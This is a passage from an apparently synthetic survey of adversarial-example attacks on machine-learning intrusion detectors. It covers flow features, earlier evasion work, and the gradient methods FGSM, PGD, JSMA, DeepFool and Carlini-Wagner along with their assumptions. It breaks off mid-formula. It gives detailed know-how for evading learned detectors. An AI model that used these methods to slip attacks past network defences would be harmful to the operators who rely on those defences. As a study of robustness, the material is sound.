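# Adversarial-example methods in intrusion detection: how they were carried over from image classifiers, and the assumptions that came with them

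## How learned intrusion detectors work, and how evasion was studied before 2013

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) monitors the traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when some of it looks malicious. Older systems match traffic against patterns that experts wrote. Many newer ones, especially in research, use a model trained on examples of traffic, and NIDS here refers to these systems. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that such a model misclassifies it. In intrusion detection, it is usually an attack altered so that the model classifies it as harmless.

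Most research on adversarial examples has concerned images (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, 2021), and the best-known methods for making them come from that work. Many of these methods use the model's gradient to find which small changes to the input would shift the output most. From 2017, researchers applied them to intrusion detectors and reported very high success. However, they mostly edited the rows of numbers that the model receives, whereas an attacker sends packets. How well such results apply to real networks therefore depends on how packets are converted into those rows.

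### From packets to an alert

When a machine on the internet tries a password on an organisation's SSH server, which accepts remote logins, the two machines exchange packets. These are small blocks of data whose headers hold addresses, port numbers and control flags. A sensor on the network copies the packets as they pass. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) explains that the sensor is passive, meaning that it does not disturb the connection and can go undetected by the machines at either end.

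A program then groups all the packets of one connection into a flow, which it summarises as one record. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* describes how a widely used program, CICFlowMeter, does this. The first packet determines which direction counts as forward. A flow under TCP, the protocol that SSH uses, normally ends when a packet with the FIN flag closes the connection. UDP, a simpler protocol, has no closing step, so a UDP flow ends after a timeout that the user chooses, for instance 600 seconds.

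For each flow, the program computes more than 80 numbers, including the duration, the packets and bytes in each direction, the largest, smallest and mean packet size, the gaps between packets, and counts of flags. This step is called feature extraction, and the list of numbers is the feature vector. If the login attempt lasts two seconds, with 12 packets forward and 10 back, the record will hold a duration of 2 seconds, packet totals of 12 and 10, and a rate of 11 packets per second. One more forward packet would raise the forward total and the rate, and would probably change the mean packet size and the gaps. Many different exchanges of packets would produce the same record, so one generally can't reconstruct the packets from it.

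Some features describe more than a single connection. In KDD Cup 99, the oldest of the datasets that researchers still use, one feature counts the connections to the same host in the past two seconds. Others cover the last 100 connections to that host. UCI's *Intrusion Detector Learning* explains that these were included because some attackers scan a network slowly, perhaps one probe a minute. The record of our login attempt would therefore depend in part on what other people's machines were doing at the time.

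Byte counts can run into the millions while an error rate lies between 0 and 1, so engineers scale each numeric column, often with x′ = (x − min) / (max − min), where the minimum and maximum come from the training data. The protocol of a connection may be TCP, UDP or ICMP. These have no natural order, so one-hot encoding replaces the single column with three, putting a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the other two. TCP becomes (1, 0, 0). A row with (0.4, 0.6, 0) in those columns would correspond to no protocol, but a model would still compute a score for it.

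The model turns the prepared row into a score, such as an estimated probability that the flow is malicious. If the score passes a threshold, the system alerts the people who run or guard the network, and they decide whether to investigate. Many systems do no more than that, although Ptacek and Newsham noted that most commercial products of their day could also react, for example by shutting down the connection. The sender normally sees neither the score nor the alert, and can at best guess at them from a dropped connection or a missing reply.

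### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

Learned detectors are broadly either supervised classifiers or anomaly detectors. A supervised classifier trains on flows labeled "benign" or with the name of an attack, then sorts new flows into those classes. An anomaly detector trains on traffic that its builders assume is normal, and scores new traffic by how far it differs from that norm. PAYL, for example, is an anomaly detector that records how often each byte value occurs in the contents of normal packets and flags packets whose frequencies differ too much. In *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, a review of 61 studies, Alatwi and Morisset (2021) write that anomaly detection could catch attacks nobody has seen before. Its weakness is false alarms, because unusual traffic is often harmless.

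Supervised training depends on someone knowing which flows were attacks. Operators of live networks have no timetable of attacks to label from, but the researchers who built the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset did, because they carried out the attacks themselves. They labelled each flow using that timetable and the addresses, ports and protocol. For example, the timetable lists an attempt to guess passwords on a file server on 14 February 2018, from 10:32 to 12:09.

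Five datasets recur throughout the research, all from test networks on which somebody staged the attacks.

- KDD Cup 99 goes back to a 1998 evaluation programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated an Air Force network, added attacks and recorded nine weeks of traffic, which yielded about seven million connection records.
- NSL-KDD is a revision of KDD Cup 99 from 2009. Its makers at the University of New Brunswick removed the huge number of repeated records, though UNB concedes that the result may still not represent real networks well. According to IEEE's *NSL-KDD*, each record has 41 features and a label, which is either "normal" or one of four families of attack. It is a table of records, without packets.
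- UNSW-NB15 comes from a laboratory in Canberra, where a commercial traffic generator produced a mixture of normal activity and nine types of attack. UNSW counts 100 gigabytes of packets, about 2.5 million records and 49 features including the label.
- CIC-IDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, covers five days of staged traffic in July 2017, again with flow features from CICFlowMeter.
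- CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is its larger successor, which the institute made with Canada's Communications Security Establishment. Fifty attacking machines faced an invented organisation of 420 computers and 30 servers in Amazon's cloud, in seven scenarios from password guessing to infiltration from inside.

The institute publishes both the recorded packets and the finished tables for the 2018 dataset. It directs readers who "want to use the AI techniques to analyze" to the tables, and mentions the packets for those who would rather extract their own features. A researcher who uses the tables can train a detector and attack it without handling any packets.

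### Measures, and what the attacker knows

The detection rate, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of malicious samples that the detector flags. The false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of benign samples that it flags. TP and FN are the numbers of malicious samples flagged and missed, and FP and TN are the numbers of benign samples flagged and passed.

Even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm the analysts who read the alerts. If a network has a million flows a day and 100 of them are malicious, a false-positive rate of 1 percent produces about 10,000 false alarms a day, against at most 100 real ones. Accuracy would hide this problem, since a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.99 percent of the flows correctly.

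Researchers usually measure evasion by the attack success rate, the share of altered malicious samples that the detector passes as benign. The rate depends on which samples are counted. Suppose a detector flags 95 of 100 attacks, but only 38 of the 100 after the attacker has altered them all. The attack success rate is then 62 percent. Some researchers leave out the five attacks that the detector missed from the start. If those five still pass after being altered, the rate becomes 57 out of 95, or 60 percent. The gap can be much wider for a detector that misses many unaltered attacks.

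Researchers also state how much the attacker knows about the target. In a white-box setting the attacker knows all of the model's internals, in a grey-box setting part of them, and in a black-box setting none. Rosenberg and colleagues classify attacks that use the model's gradients as white-box, those that use its confidence scores as grey-box, and those that use only the predicted label as black-box.

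Even the last of these assumes that the attacker learns the verdict on each attempt. That is realistic for an online image classifier, which returns its answer to whoever uploaded the picture, but a NIDS reports to its operator. Alatwi and Morisset describe an attacker who probes the detector repeatedly and infers the verdict from signs such as whether an acknowledgement arrives. That may work where the system blocks what it flags. Where it only alerts, the attacker sees the same reply whether or not the traffic was flagged, and the probing itself may set off alarms.

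### Evasion before adversarial examples

Researchers studied how to evade intrusion detectors long before they used gradients to do it. Ptacek and Newsham examined commercial detectors that searched traffic for known patterns. They attacked the step before the pattern matching, in which the detector reconstructs a message from packets. The detector has to predict what the receiving machine will do with each packet, and it often lacks the information to do so. Most operating systems reject a packet whose checksum is wrong, but some older ones may accept it. A machine that has run out of memory drops packets that the detector has already counted as received. An attacker can exploit such differences to make the detector reconstruct a different message from the one the target receives. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial detectors, and all four were vulnerable to every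 class of attack they tried.

None of that involved a model, but it set the standard that an evasion counted only if the target machine received a working attack. The same requirement shaped the first studies of detectors that learn. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, examined pH, a detector that runs on the protected machine. It records a program's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and learns which short sequences of calls occur in normal use. In a mimicry attack, the intruder carries out the harmful actions inside a longer sequence that the detector accepts as normal, filling the gaps with calls that have no effect.

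Wagner and Soto took an existing exploit for a file-transfer server and wrote a program to search for a version that would raise no alarm. The program found none, because three of the exploit's calls could not be reached through any sequence in the server's normal behaviour, and padding could not hide them. The search succeeded only after they rewrote the exploit to do comparable damage without those calls. They checked the final sequence against a second, stricter detector, but acknowledged that they never built the modified exploit or ran it on a protected machine. They considered one exploit against one program enough to show that the risk existed, but too little to show how large it was.

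Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, applied the idea to network traffic, with PAYL as the detector to evade. Attackers already had tools that encoded the same malicious code differently each time to defeat pattern matching. In a blending attack, they choose an encoding that makes each byte value occur about as often as in normal traffic, then pad the packet to bring it closer still. But the parts of the packet that exploit a flaw in the attacked system and decode the rest can take only certain forms. If those parts alone deviate from normal traffic by more than the detector's threshold allows, no blending attack exists.

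Fogla and Lee proved that finding the best encoding is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This made evasion little harder in practice. For the simpler version of PAYL, standard optimisation software came within 0.2 percent of the best solution in 6.5 seconds on average. The experiments trained the detector on 14 days of recorded traffic and gave the attacker part of one further day to approximate normal traffic. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the blended packets stayed below it once the attack was spread over enough of them. A version of PAYL that counted pairs of bytes was harder to evade, and the attacker had to send at least 2,190 bytes instead of 1,460. An operator who wants fewer false alarms has to tolerate larger deviations, which lets more blended attacks through.

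Both studies assumed that the attacker knew a lot about the detector. Wagner and Soto argued that the code of any popular detector would leak sooner or later, and that an intruder could estimate a program's normal behaviour from other machines running the same software. They did not test how good such an estimate would be. Fogla and Lee assumed that the attacker knew the detector's features and algorithm and could roughly guess its threshold.

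A more abstract line of research began with spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Changing feature i of a sample from xᵢ to xᵢ′ costs the adversary Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′), and the cost of the whole change is the sum:

W(x, x′) = Σᵢ Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′)

The adversary looks for the x′ with the smallest drawbacks among those the classifier labels innocent, and uses it only if the gain from getting through outweighs those drawbacks. A spammer, for example, will not disguise an email so thoroughly that it no longer sells anything. The classifier's designer can work out this best response in advance and adjust the classifier to it. On collections of email, the adjusted classifier did far better against such an adversary than an ordinary classifier did.

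This is already close to the later idea of an adversarial example, the nearest input that the model gets wrong, except that distance here measures how difficult the changes are for the attacker. The difficulty can be infinite where a change is impossible. But each feature is assigned its difficulty separately, and the total is a sum. That is tolerable for the words of an email, which a spammer can add or remove one at a time. In a flow record, a single extra packet changes several features at once, which a sum of separate difficulties cannot express.

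Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that each side knew everything about the other, but acknowledged that this was unlikely in practice. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic. They studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it, and gave efficient methods for doing so against linear models, again tested on spam filtering.

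### Why success elsewhere did not carry over

By 2010 researchers had published many learned anomaly detectors, but hardly anyone ran one on a working network. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding something new, which is what people wanted from an anomaly detector. They also argued that errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in the fields where learning had succeeded. A wrong book recommendation does a shop very little harm, and a spelling checker can correct the mistakes of a program that reads printed text. But each false alarm from an intrusion detector takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack may do serious damage.

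Traffic also varies so much, even within one network and from one hour to the next, that it is hard to establish a stable definition of "normal". When a detector flags unusual traffic, the operator must still find out whether the cause is an attack or something harmless, such as a new backup program. Sommer and Paxson called this difficulty the semantic gap. Sound testing was hard as well, because organisations rarely share their traffic and the public datasets were by then a decade old. Sommer and Paxson advised picking a narrow task, understanding the threat, and finding out why a detector works before trusting its scores.

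Sommer and Paxson also discussed evasion, but they thought that getting a learned detector to work at all was the more pressing problem for most sites. Exploiting the peculiarities of a particular learned model takes time and expertise, and many attackers go after whatever machines are vulnerable.

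## The attacks on image classifiers and what they take for granted, 2013 to 2017

Between 2013 and 2017, researchers reduced much of the specialised work that Sommer and Paxson had described to a short calculation using the model's gradient. They worked mostly with image classifiers, which take the brightness of each pixel and return a class, such as "ostrich" or "7". The calculation isn't specific to images, so it can be run just as easily on a flow record, but the result is meaningful only if several assumptions that suit pixels also hold for flow records.

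### How a gradient shows what to change

A neural network computes its output from an input x and a large set of numbers θ, its parameters. The loss, J(θ, x, y), measures how wrong that output is, and is high when the network gives the correct class y a low probability. The training program works out how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

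The attacks also use the gradient of the loss, but they change the input and leave the parameters fixed, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ, has one number for each input value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. If the number for a pixel is 5, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.05. If it is −5, darkening the pixel by 0.01 has the same effect. The attacker shifts many values in the directions that raise the loss, which lowers the model's probability for the correct class until another class has a higher one. To get a particular wrong class t, the attacker lowers J(θ, x, t) instead.

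The gradient describes the model only close to the current input and may differ further away. Some attacks therefore recompute it after each of many small steps, while others take a single step.

### A first attack from security research

Gradient-based evasion began with malware. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, studied detectors of malicious PDF files. Such a detector computes a score g(x) and flags the file if the score is zero or more. Starting from a malicious file with features x⁰, the attacker looks for the x that solves

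minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d is a measure of distance and d_max is the most the attacker may change. The attacker follows the gradient of g downhill in small steps, and whenever a step goes beyond d_max, moves back to the edge of the permitted region. It would be enough to get the score just below zero, but the operator could undo such an attack by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore pushed the score as low as the limit allowed.

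The features were counts of keywords that mark the objects inside a PDF. Removing an object tends to corrupt the file, whereas adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues let the counts rise but not fall. They measured distance as the number of keywords added. Like the costs in Dalvi and colleagues' spam game, this distance measured changes the attacker would have to make.

Biggio and colleagues trained the detectors on 500 files and set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. A linear support vector machine, which computes a weighted sum of the features, missed almost every malicious file once 5 to 10 keywords had been added. Neural networks were harder to evade at first, because their gradient was close to zero for most malicious files and the search stopped. They became much easier to evade when Biggio and colleagues added a term that steered the search towards typical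 harmless files. Biggio and colleagues compared this to attacks that imitate normal traffic to evade intrusion detectors.

*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) credits Biggio and colleagues with the first gradient-based evasion attack. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), later attacks on both malware detectors and image classifiers used the same formulation. But most of the image attacks dropped its restriction on which features could change, since any pixel can become brighter or darker.

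### Small changes to images

At the end of 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make image classifiers fail with changes people could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. For an image x and a chosen wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r that produced that class:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

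Here f(x) is the class that the model assigns to x, and ‖r‖₂ is the straight-line length of the change. The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem approximately with a standard optimisation method and found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change evidently mattered far more than its size, because the classifier still got 51 percent of the digits right when random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had left them hardly readable.

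The length used here belongs to a family of distances called Lp norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a change v = x′ − x:

‖v‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is the straight-line distance, L2. As p grows, the largest single change dominates, and L∞ is the size of that change. L0 is the number of values that changed, regardless of how much.

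The choice of norm determines what the altered input looks like. Suppose a model computes the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ + b from two inputs. The score starts at 1, and the decision flips at 0. Each row of the table shows the smallest change, measured by one norm, that brings the score down to 0.

| Distance kept smallest | Change to x₁ | Change to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, the largest single change | −0.143 | +0.143 |
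| L2, the straight-line distance | −0.120 | +0.160 |
| L0, the number of values changed | 0 | +0.250 |

Under L∞ both inputs move equally far, although x₂ has more influence. Under L2 they move in proportion to their influence. Under L0 only one input moves, so it has to move further.

### FGSM, BIM and PGD

The best-known attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

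x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one and y the true class. The sign function replaces each positive number in the gradient with 1 and each negative number with −1. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attack may make, measured here in L∞. Every input value with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by exactly ε, however much it matters to the model. The attack requires a single gradient calculation, and its designers cared more about speed than about making the smallest possible change.

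Goodfellow and colleagues attributed its success to the number of inputs. If a model adds up n input values with weights of average size m, an attack with budget ε can shift the sum by ε × m × n. An image of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours has 268,203 values, so a budget of 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01 shift the sum by about 19. With the same budget and weights, the shift for the 41 features of NSL-KDD would be about 0.003. The argument is therefore much weaker for a short table row than for a photograph, although a model with few inputs isn't necessarily safe, because its weights may well be larger.

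Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are linear enough to be vulnerable to the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which contradicts the basic premise of that explanation. The attack works even if the explanation is wrong. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 made a simple digit classifier wrong 99.9 percent of the time and a stronger network wrong 89.4 percent of the time. That is a large change for a photograph, but Goodfellow and colleagues considered it fair for handwritten digits, because nearly all their pixels are either ink or blank and people could still read them.

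Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts at x⁽⁰⁾ = x and repeats

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Clip(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)))

where k counts the steps and α is the step size. Clip pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its original, and keeps every pixel in the valid range from 0 to 255. The L∞ budget is the same as in FGSM, but because the attack recomputes the gradient each time, it can change direction along the way. Some pixels end up well inside the budget, and the result disturbs the image less.

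Madry and colleagues introduced projected gradient descent (PGD) in 2017. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) describes it as BIM with a random start. The attack begins at x⁽⁰⁾ = x + u, where each uᵢ is a random number between −ε and ε, and then follows the BIM formula. Starting from different points can find weaknesses that one path would miss.

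### JSMA, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack

Papernot and colleagues wanted to change as few inputs as possible. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses the gradient of each output of the model. Let Fⱼ(x) be the probability that the model assigns to class j, and t the class the attacker wants. For each input i, the attack computes two numbers:

aᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ and bᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ

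The first gives the effect on the target class of raising input i, and the second gives the effect on all other classes together. The saliency of the input is

S(x, t)[i] = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0, and otherwise aᵢ · |bᵢ|

A high value in the saliency map means that raising that input increases the model's output for the target class t and decreases the combined output for the other classes. The attack changes the most salient input by a fixed amount θ (unrelated to the model's parameters), recomputes the map, and repeats until the model outputs t or the attack reaches a limit on the number of changed inputs. A second version of the map shows which inputs to lower.

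On handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues chose pixels in pairs and turned them fully on. The attack produced the chosen class in 97 percent of cases and changed 4 percent of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784. This keeps L0 small but doesn't limit how much each pixel changes, and the altered digits have visible specks. Changing only a few features seems a natural choice for flow records, but the saliency map, unlike Biggio and colleagues' keyword rule, does not account for which inputs an attacker can change.

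Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, aimed for the smallest L2 change that alters the decision. For a model with two classes, whose decision depends on the sign of a score f(x), each step is

r⁽ᵏ⁾ = −f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) / ‖∇f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)‖₂² · ∇f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)

The formula treats the model as linear around the current point x⁽ᵏ⁾ and moves to the nearest point where the score would be zero. In the two-input example above, one step gives exactly the L2 row of the table. Real networks are nonlinear, so DeepFool repeats the step until the class changes, and goes 2 percent further to make sure of crossing the boundary. With more than two classes, it moves toward the nearest boundary. On one large image network, DeepFool's changes were about 25 times smaller in L2 than FGSM's, although FGSM was designed for a different norm. Biggio and colleagues had warned that a small adjustment of the threshold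 would catch inputs that, like DeepFool's, have only just crossed the boundary.

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack (Wagner had also co-written the 2002 study of mimicry attacks) lets the attacker choose how firmly the model gets the answer wrong. It solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ) subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

where δ is the change and h measures how far the attack is from its goal:

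h(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the raw score for class i, before the model converts scores into probabilities. h is positive while another class outscores the target t. It falls as the target pulls ahead and stops falling once the lead reaches κ, so a larger κ gives a more confident mistake. The constant c balances causing the mistake against keeping the change small, and the attack searches for the smallest c that works. The attack keeps pixels valid by writing each one as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over wᵢ.

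Carlini and Wagner also built versions for L0 and L∞, and tried all of them on networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. The new attacks succeeded on every image. They were slow, but they became the standard for testing defences.

### Transferability and surrogate models

All of these formulas require the model's gradients, which an outsider does not normally have. An attacker without them usually trains a surrogate model to stand in for the target, then attacks the surrogate with full knowledge of it. This works only if adversarial examples made for the surrogate also fool the target, a tendency known as transferability.

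Biggio and colleagues had already tried this on PDF files. Their attacker knew which features the detector used and what type of model it was, but not its training files or parameters. The attacker collected 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector had trained on, used the detector to label them and trained a surrogate on the labels. The attack was only slightly less successful than one with full knowledge of the detector. But the surrogate shared much with its target, including the feature representation and the source of the files.

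Szegedy and colleagues measured how often adversarial digits made for one model fooled another, using six models with different designs. The rate ranged from 2 to 87 percent, depending on the pair. Examples made for a network with two layers of 100 units fooled a similar network with layers of 200 units only 6.6 percent of the time, while examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3 percent of the time. These rates are well above the effect of random noise, but they don't make transfer reliable. The attacks looked for the smallest change that would fool the first model, which left little margin for fooling a second. Carlini and Wagner showed that examples with a high κ transferred much better, even to a network trained to resist attack.

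Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that an example made to fool one model often fools another because models trained for the same task learn similar weights. When a simple classifier and a deeper network both misclassified an example made for the deeper one, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 percent of the time.

Later researchers used transferability to attack models they could only query. *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) summarises the procedure. The attacker sends inputs to the target, records the labels it returns, trains a surrogate on the labelled inputs, and uses adversarial examples made for the surrogate against the target. The attacker does not need the target's gradients but still has to see its labels.

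### What the methods take for granted

Researchers soon no longer had to program the attacks themselves, because CleverHans, a free software library, provided FGSM as a ready-made function that takes a model, an input and a budget. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes an option to clip the result to the range of valid input values. An image needs no further validity check, but a value in a flow record can lie within its range and still be impossible. The assumption that any input within range is valid is one of six built into the image attacks.

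1. The attacker can set every input value. Someone who uploads a picture to an online classifier does control every pixel, and Kurakin and colleagues noted that all earlier work on adversarial examples for neural networks let the attacker feed data directly to the model. In network traffic, Sheatsley and colleagues point out, an attacker cannot freely set features such as round-trip times.

2. The values are continuous, independent and on one scale. All pixels share the range 0 to 255, and any combination of them is an image, if perhaps a strange one. Real pixel values are whole numbers, but Carlini and Wagner found that with a budget of 0.1, rounding rarely affected whether FGSM succeeded. A flow record mixes byte counts, rates and yes-or-no columns, and many of them depend on one another. No real UDP flow, for example, has TCP flags set.

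3. A change with a small norm leaves the meaning unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that a tiny change to a picture does not normally alter what it shows. Goodfellow and colleagues added that a classifier has no reason to react to differences smaller than the precision of an ordinary image file, which is 1/255 of the range. Nobody looks at a flow record, and what has to stay the same is that the attack works. If byte counts range up to 10 million and the engineers have scaled them to between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.01 allows a change of 100,000 bytes, yet it can't turn a 0 into a 1 in a yes-or-no column.

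4. The model's input is the object itself. An attacker who saves the altered pixels as a file has the altered picture. An attacker who alters a flow record must still find packets that produce it. Biggio and colleagues saw this problem in 2013. They considered it straightforward to build a PDF with the desired keyword counts, but warned that some features are hard to turn back into real objects, such as counts of short byte sequences.

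5. The attacker has the gradients or a good surrogate. Anyone can download trained image classifiers with all their parameters, and online services answer queries from strangers. Carlini and Wagner called full access a realistic assumption, because an attacker could train a substitute. elShehaby and Matrawy consider it highly unrealistic for a NIDS, which outsiders cannot query. The model must also have useful gradients in the first place. A decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of thresholds, does not.

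6. The model stays fixed. Researchers who study images usually test a published network whose parameters never change, which makes their results comparable. In practice, an operator can retrain the model after the attacker has prepared the examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a new digit network partly on adversarial examples. It misclassified 19.6 percent of the examples made for the original network, which had itself failed on 89.4 percent of such examples. The operators of a NIDS may retrain simply because their traffic has changed.

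### When images stopped fitting the assumptions

Some of these assumptions came into doubt for images too. Kurakin and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker can't feed pixels directly to the model. They printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photos to the classifier. They used 102 randomly chosen images for each attack method and limit on pixel changes, and did nothing to help the alterations survive being printed and photographed.

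Printing and photographing the altered images barely weakened FGSM. With pixel changes limited to 16 on the 255-point scale, the classifier was right on 36.3 percent of the altered images when given them directly and on 36.4 percent when given photos of them. An iterative attack that aimed for the class the model ranked least likely cut accuracy to 1 percent on direct input but only to 60 percent on photos, compared with 71 percent for photos of unaltered images. An attack's strength on direct input was therefore a poor guide to its strength on photos. Kurakin and colleagues thought that the camera more easily destroyed the finer changes that the iterative attack relied on.

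The photos were all taken from roughly straight ahead. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a method for computing alterations that also survive changes of viewpoint, by taking many possible views into account. An attacker can do this for a camera because its effects on a picture are fairly easy to simulate and the picture keeps its layout. Feature extraction, by contrast, usually provides no gradient leading back to the packets.

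The rule that changes must be small also drew criticism. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined the situations researchers had used to justify studying small-norm attacks on images. According to Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Gilmer's group found no realistic case in which the attacker needed the change to be imperceptible, and a cruder attack would often work. Someone who can edit an image's pixels before it reaches the model can often replace the whole image.

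After examining, with full access, machine-learning systems that had millions of users, Evtimov and colleagues also concluded that most of the attackers who mattered could not make tiny changes to a model's input, but that nothing would stop them from making large ones. Many of the weaknesses they found were outside the models, in the ordinary code that combined the models' outputs. Like those attackers, a network intruder may easily be able to send ten times as many bytes without harming the attack, but be unable to make a tiny change to a feature that depends on other people's connections.

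## The first attacks on intrusion detection models, 2017 to 2019

The first researchers to use the image attacks on intrusion detectors assumed an attacker who could make precise changes to nearly any number in a record, including numbers that depend on other people's connections. Most of the studies used NSL-KDD, which contains no packets, so the experiments did not address what the attacker would have to send to produce those changes. The attacks needed little adaptation, and the studies reported high success.

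### Why the methods carried over so easily

Like an image classifier, a neural intrusion detector takes a fixed-length list of numbers, returns a score for each class and has gradients that an attack can follow. Min-max scaling puts flow features in the range 0 to 1, which many image attacks also use for pixels. Public datasets supplied ready-made feature vectors.

Libraries such as CleverHans supplied the attacks, which left researchers little work to do. In a slightly later study, *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021), Debicha, Debatty and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on NSL-KDD and attacked it with IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which is also free. As they raised the maximum perturbation ε, accuracy fell from 99.61 percent to 14.13 percent under FGSM and to 8.85 percent under BIM and PGD.

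Accuracy is the usual measure in image research, where any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. In this test set, 13,468 of the 25,193 records were harmless, so accuracy could have fallen below 15 percent only if the attacks also made most of the harmless records look malicious, which an intruder who wants to go unnoticed has no reason to do. The detection rate would have been a better measure of evasion.

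### Surrogates and full access

Maria Rigaki's master's thesis, *Adversarial Deep Learning Against Intrusion Detection Classifiers* (2017), was one of the earliest of these studies. Rigaki and Elragal also presented the work at a NATO research group's workshop, described in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018). According to a survey by Rosenberg and colleagues, Rigaki and Elragal used FGSM and JSMA to alter NSL-KDD records until the altered records fooled a simple neural network, which served as a surrogate. They then gave these records to a decision tree, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and a linear support vector machine.

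Rigaki reports in the thesis that the attacks lowered accuracy by 5 to 28 percent, depending on the classifier, while changing the original sample by 6.25 percent. If that percentage is the share of features changed, it would be two or three of the original 41, and it presumably refers to JSMA, since FGSM changes every input with a non-zero gradient. Rigaki considered the small change a sign that the approach could be practical.

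In their survey, Rosenberg and colleagues rate the attack as effective, which they define as a success rate above 90 percent. That is hard to reconcile with an accuracy loss of at most 28 percent, unless the higher rate was measured on the surrogate. The smaller figure is more relevant to an attacker who cannot see inside the detector.

Other researchers gave the attacker full access to the model. Warzyński and Kołaczek (2018), in *Intrusion detection systems vulnerability on adversarial examples*, tried FGSM against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD and called their results preliminary. Wang (2018), in *Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries*, compared more attacks on the same dataset, adding JSMA, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack. All the attacks Wang tested could mislead the detector.

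Wang also examined the role of individual features in the adversarial examples, and used this to discuss whether the attacks were feasible. An attack that relies on changing the number of bytes sent is a more plausible threat than one that relies on changing features that depend on other people's connections, even if both change the same number of features by the same amount.

### Attacks without the detector's gradients

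Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples Against the Deep Learning Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, assumed an attacker with no inside information about the neural network. They tried three approaches. One was to train a surrogate and use Carlini and Wagner's attack on it. Another used a generative network like the one described below. The third was zeroth-order optimisation, which its designers had demonstrated on photographs in *ZOO* (2017). It estimates the gradient by changing one input at a time and comparing the model's scores:

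∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

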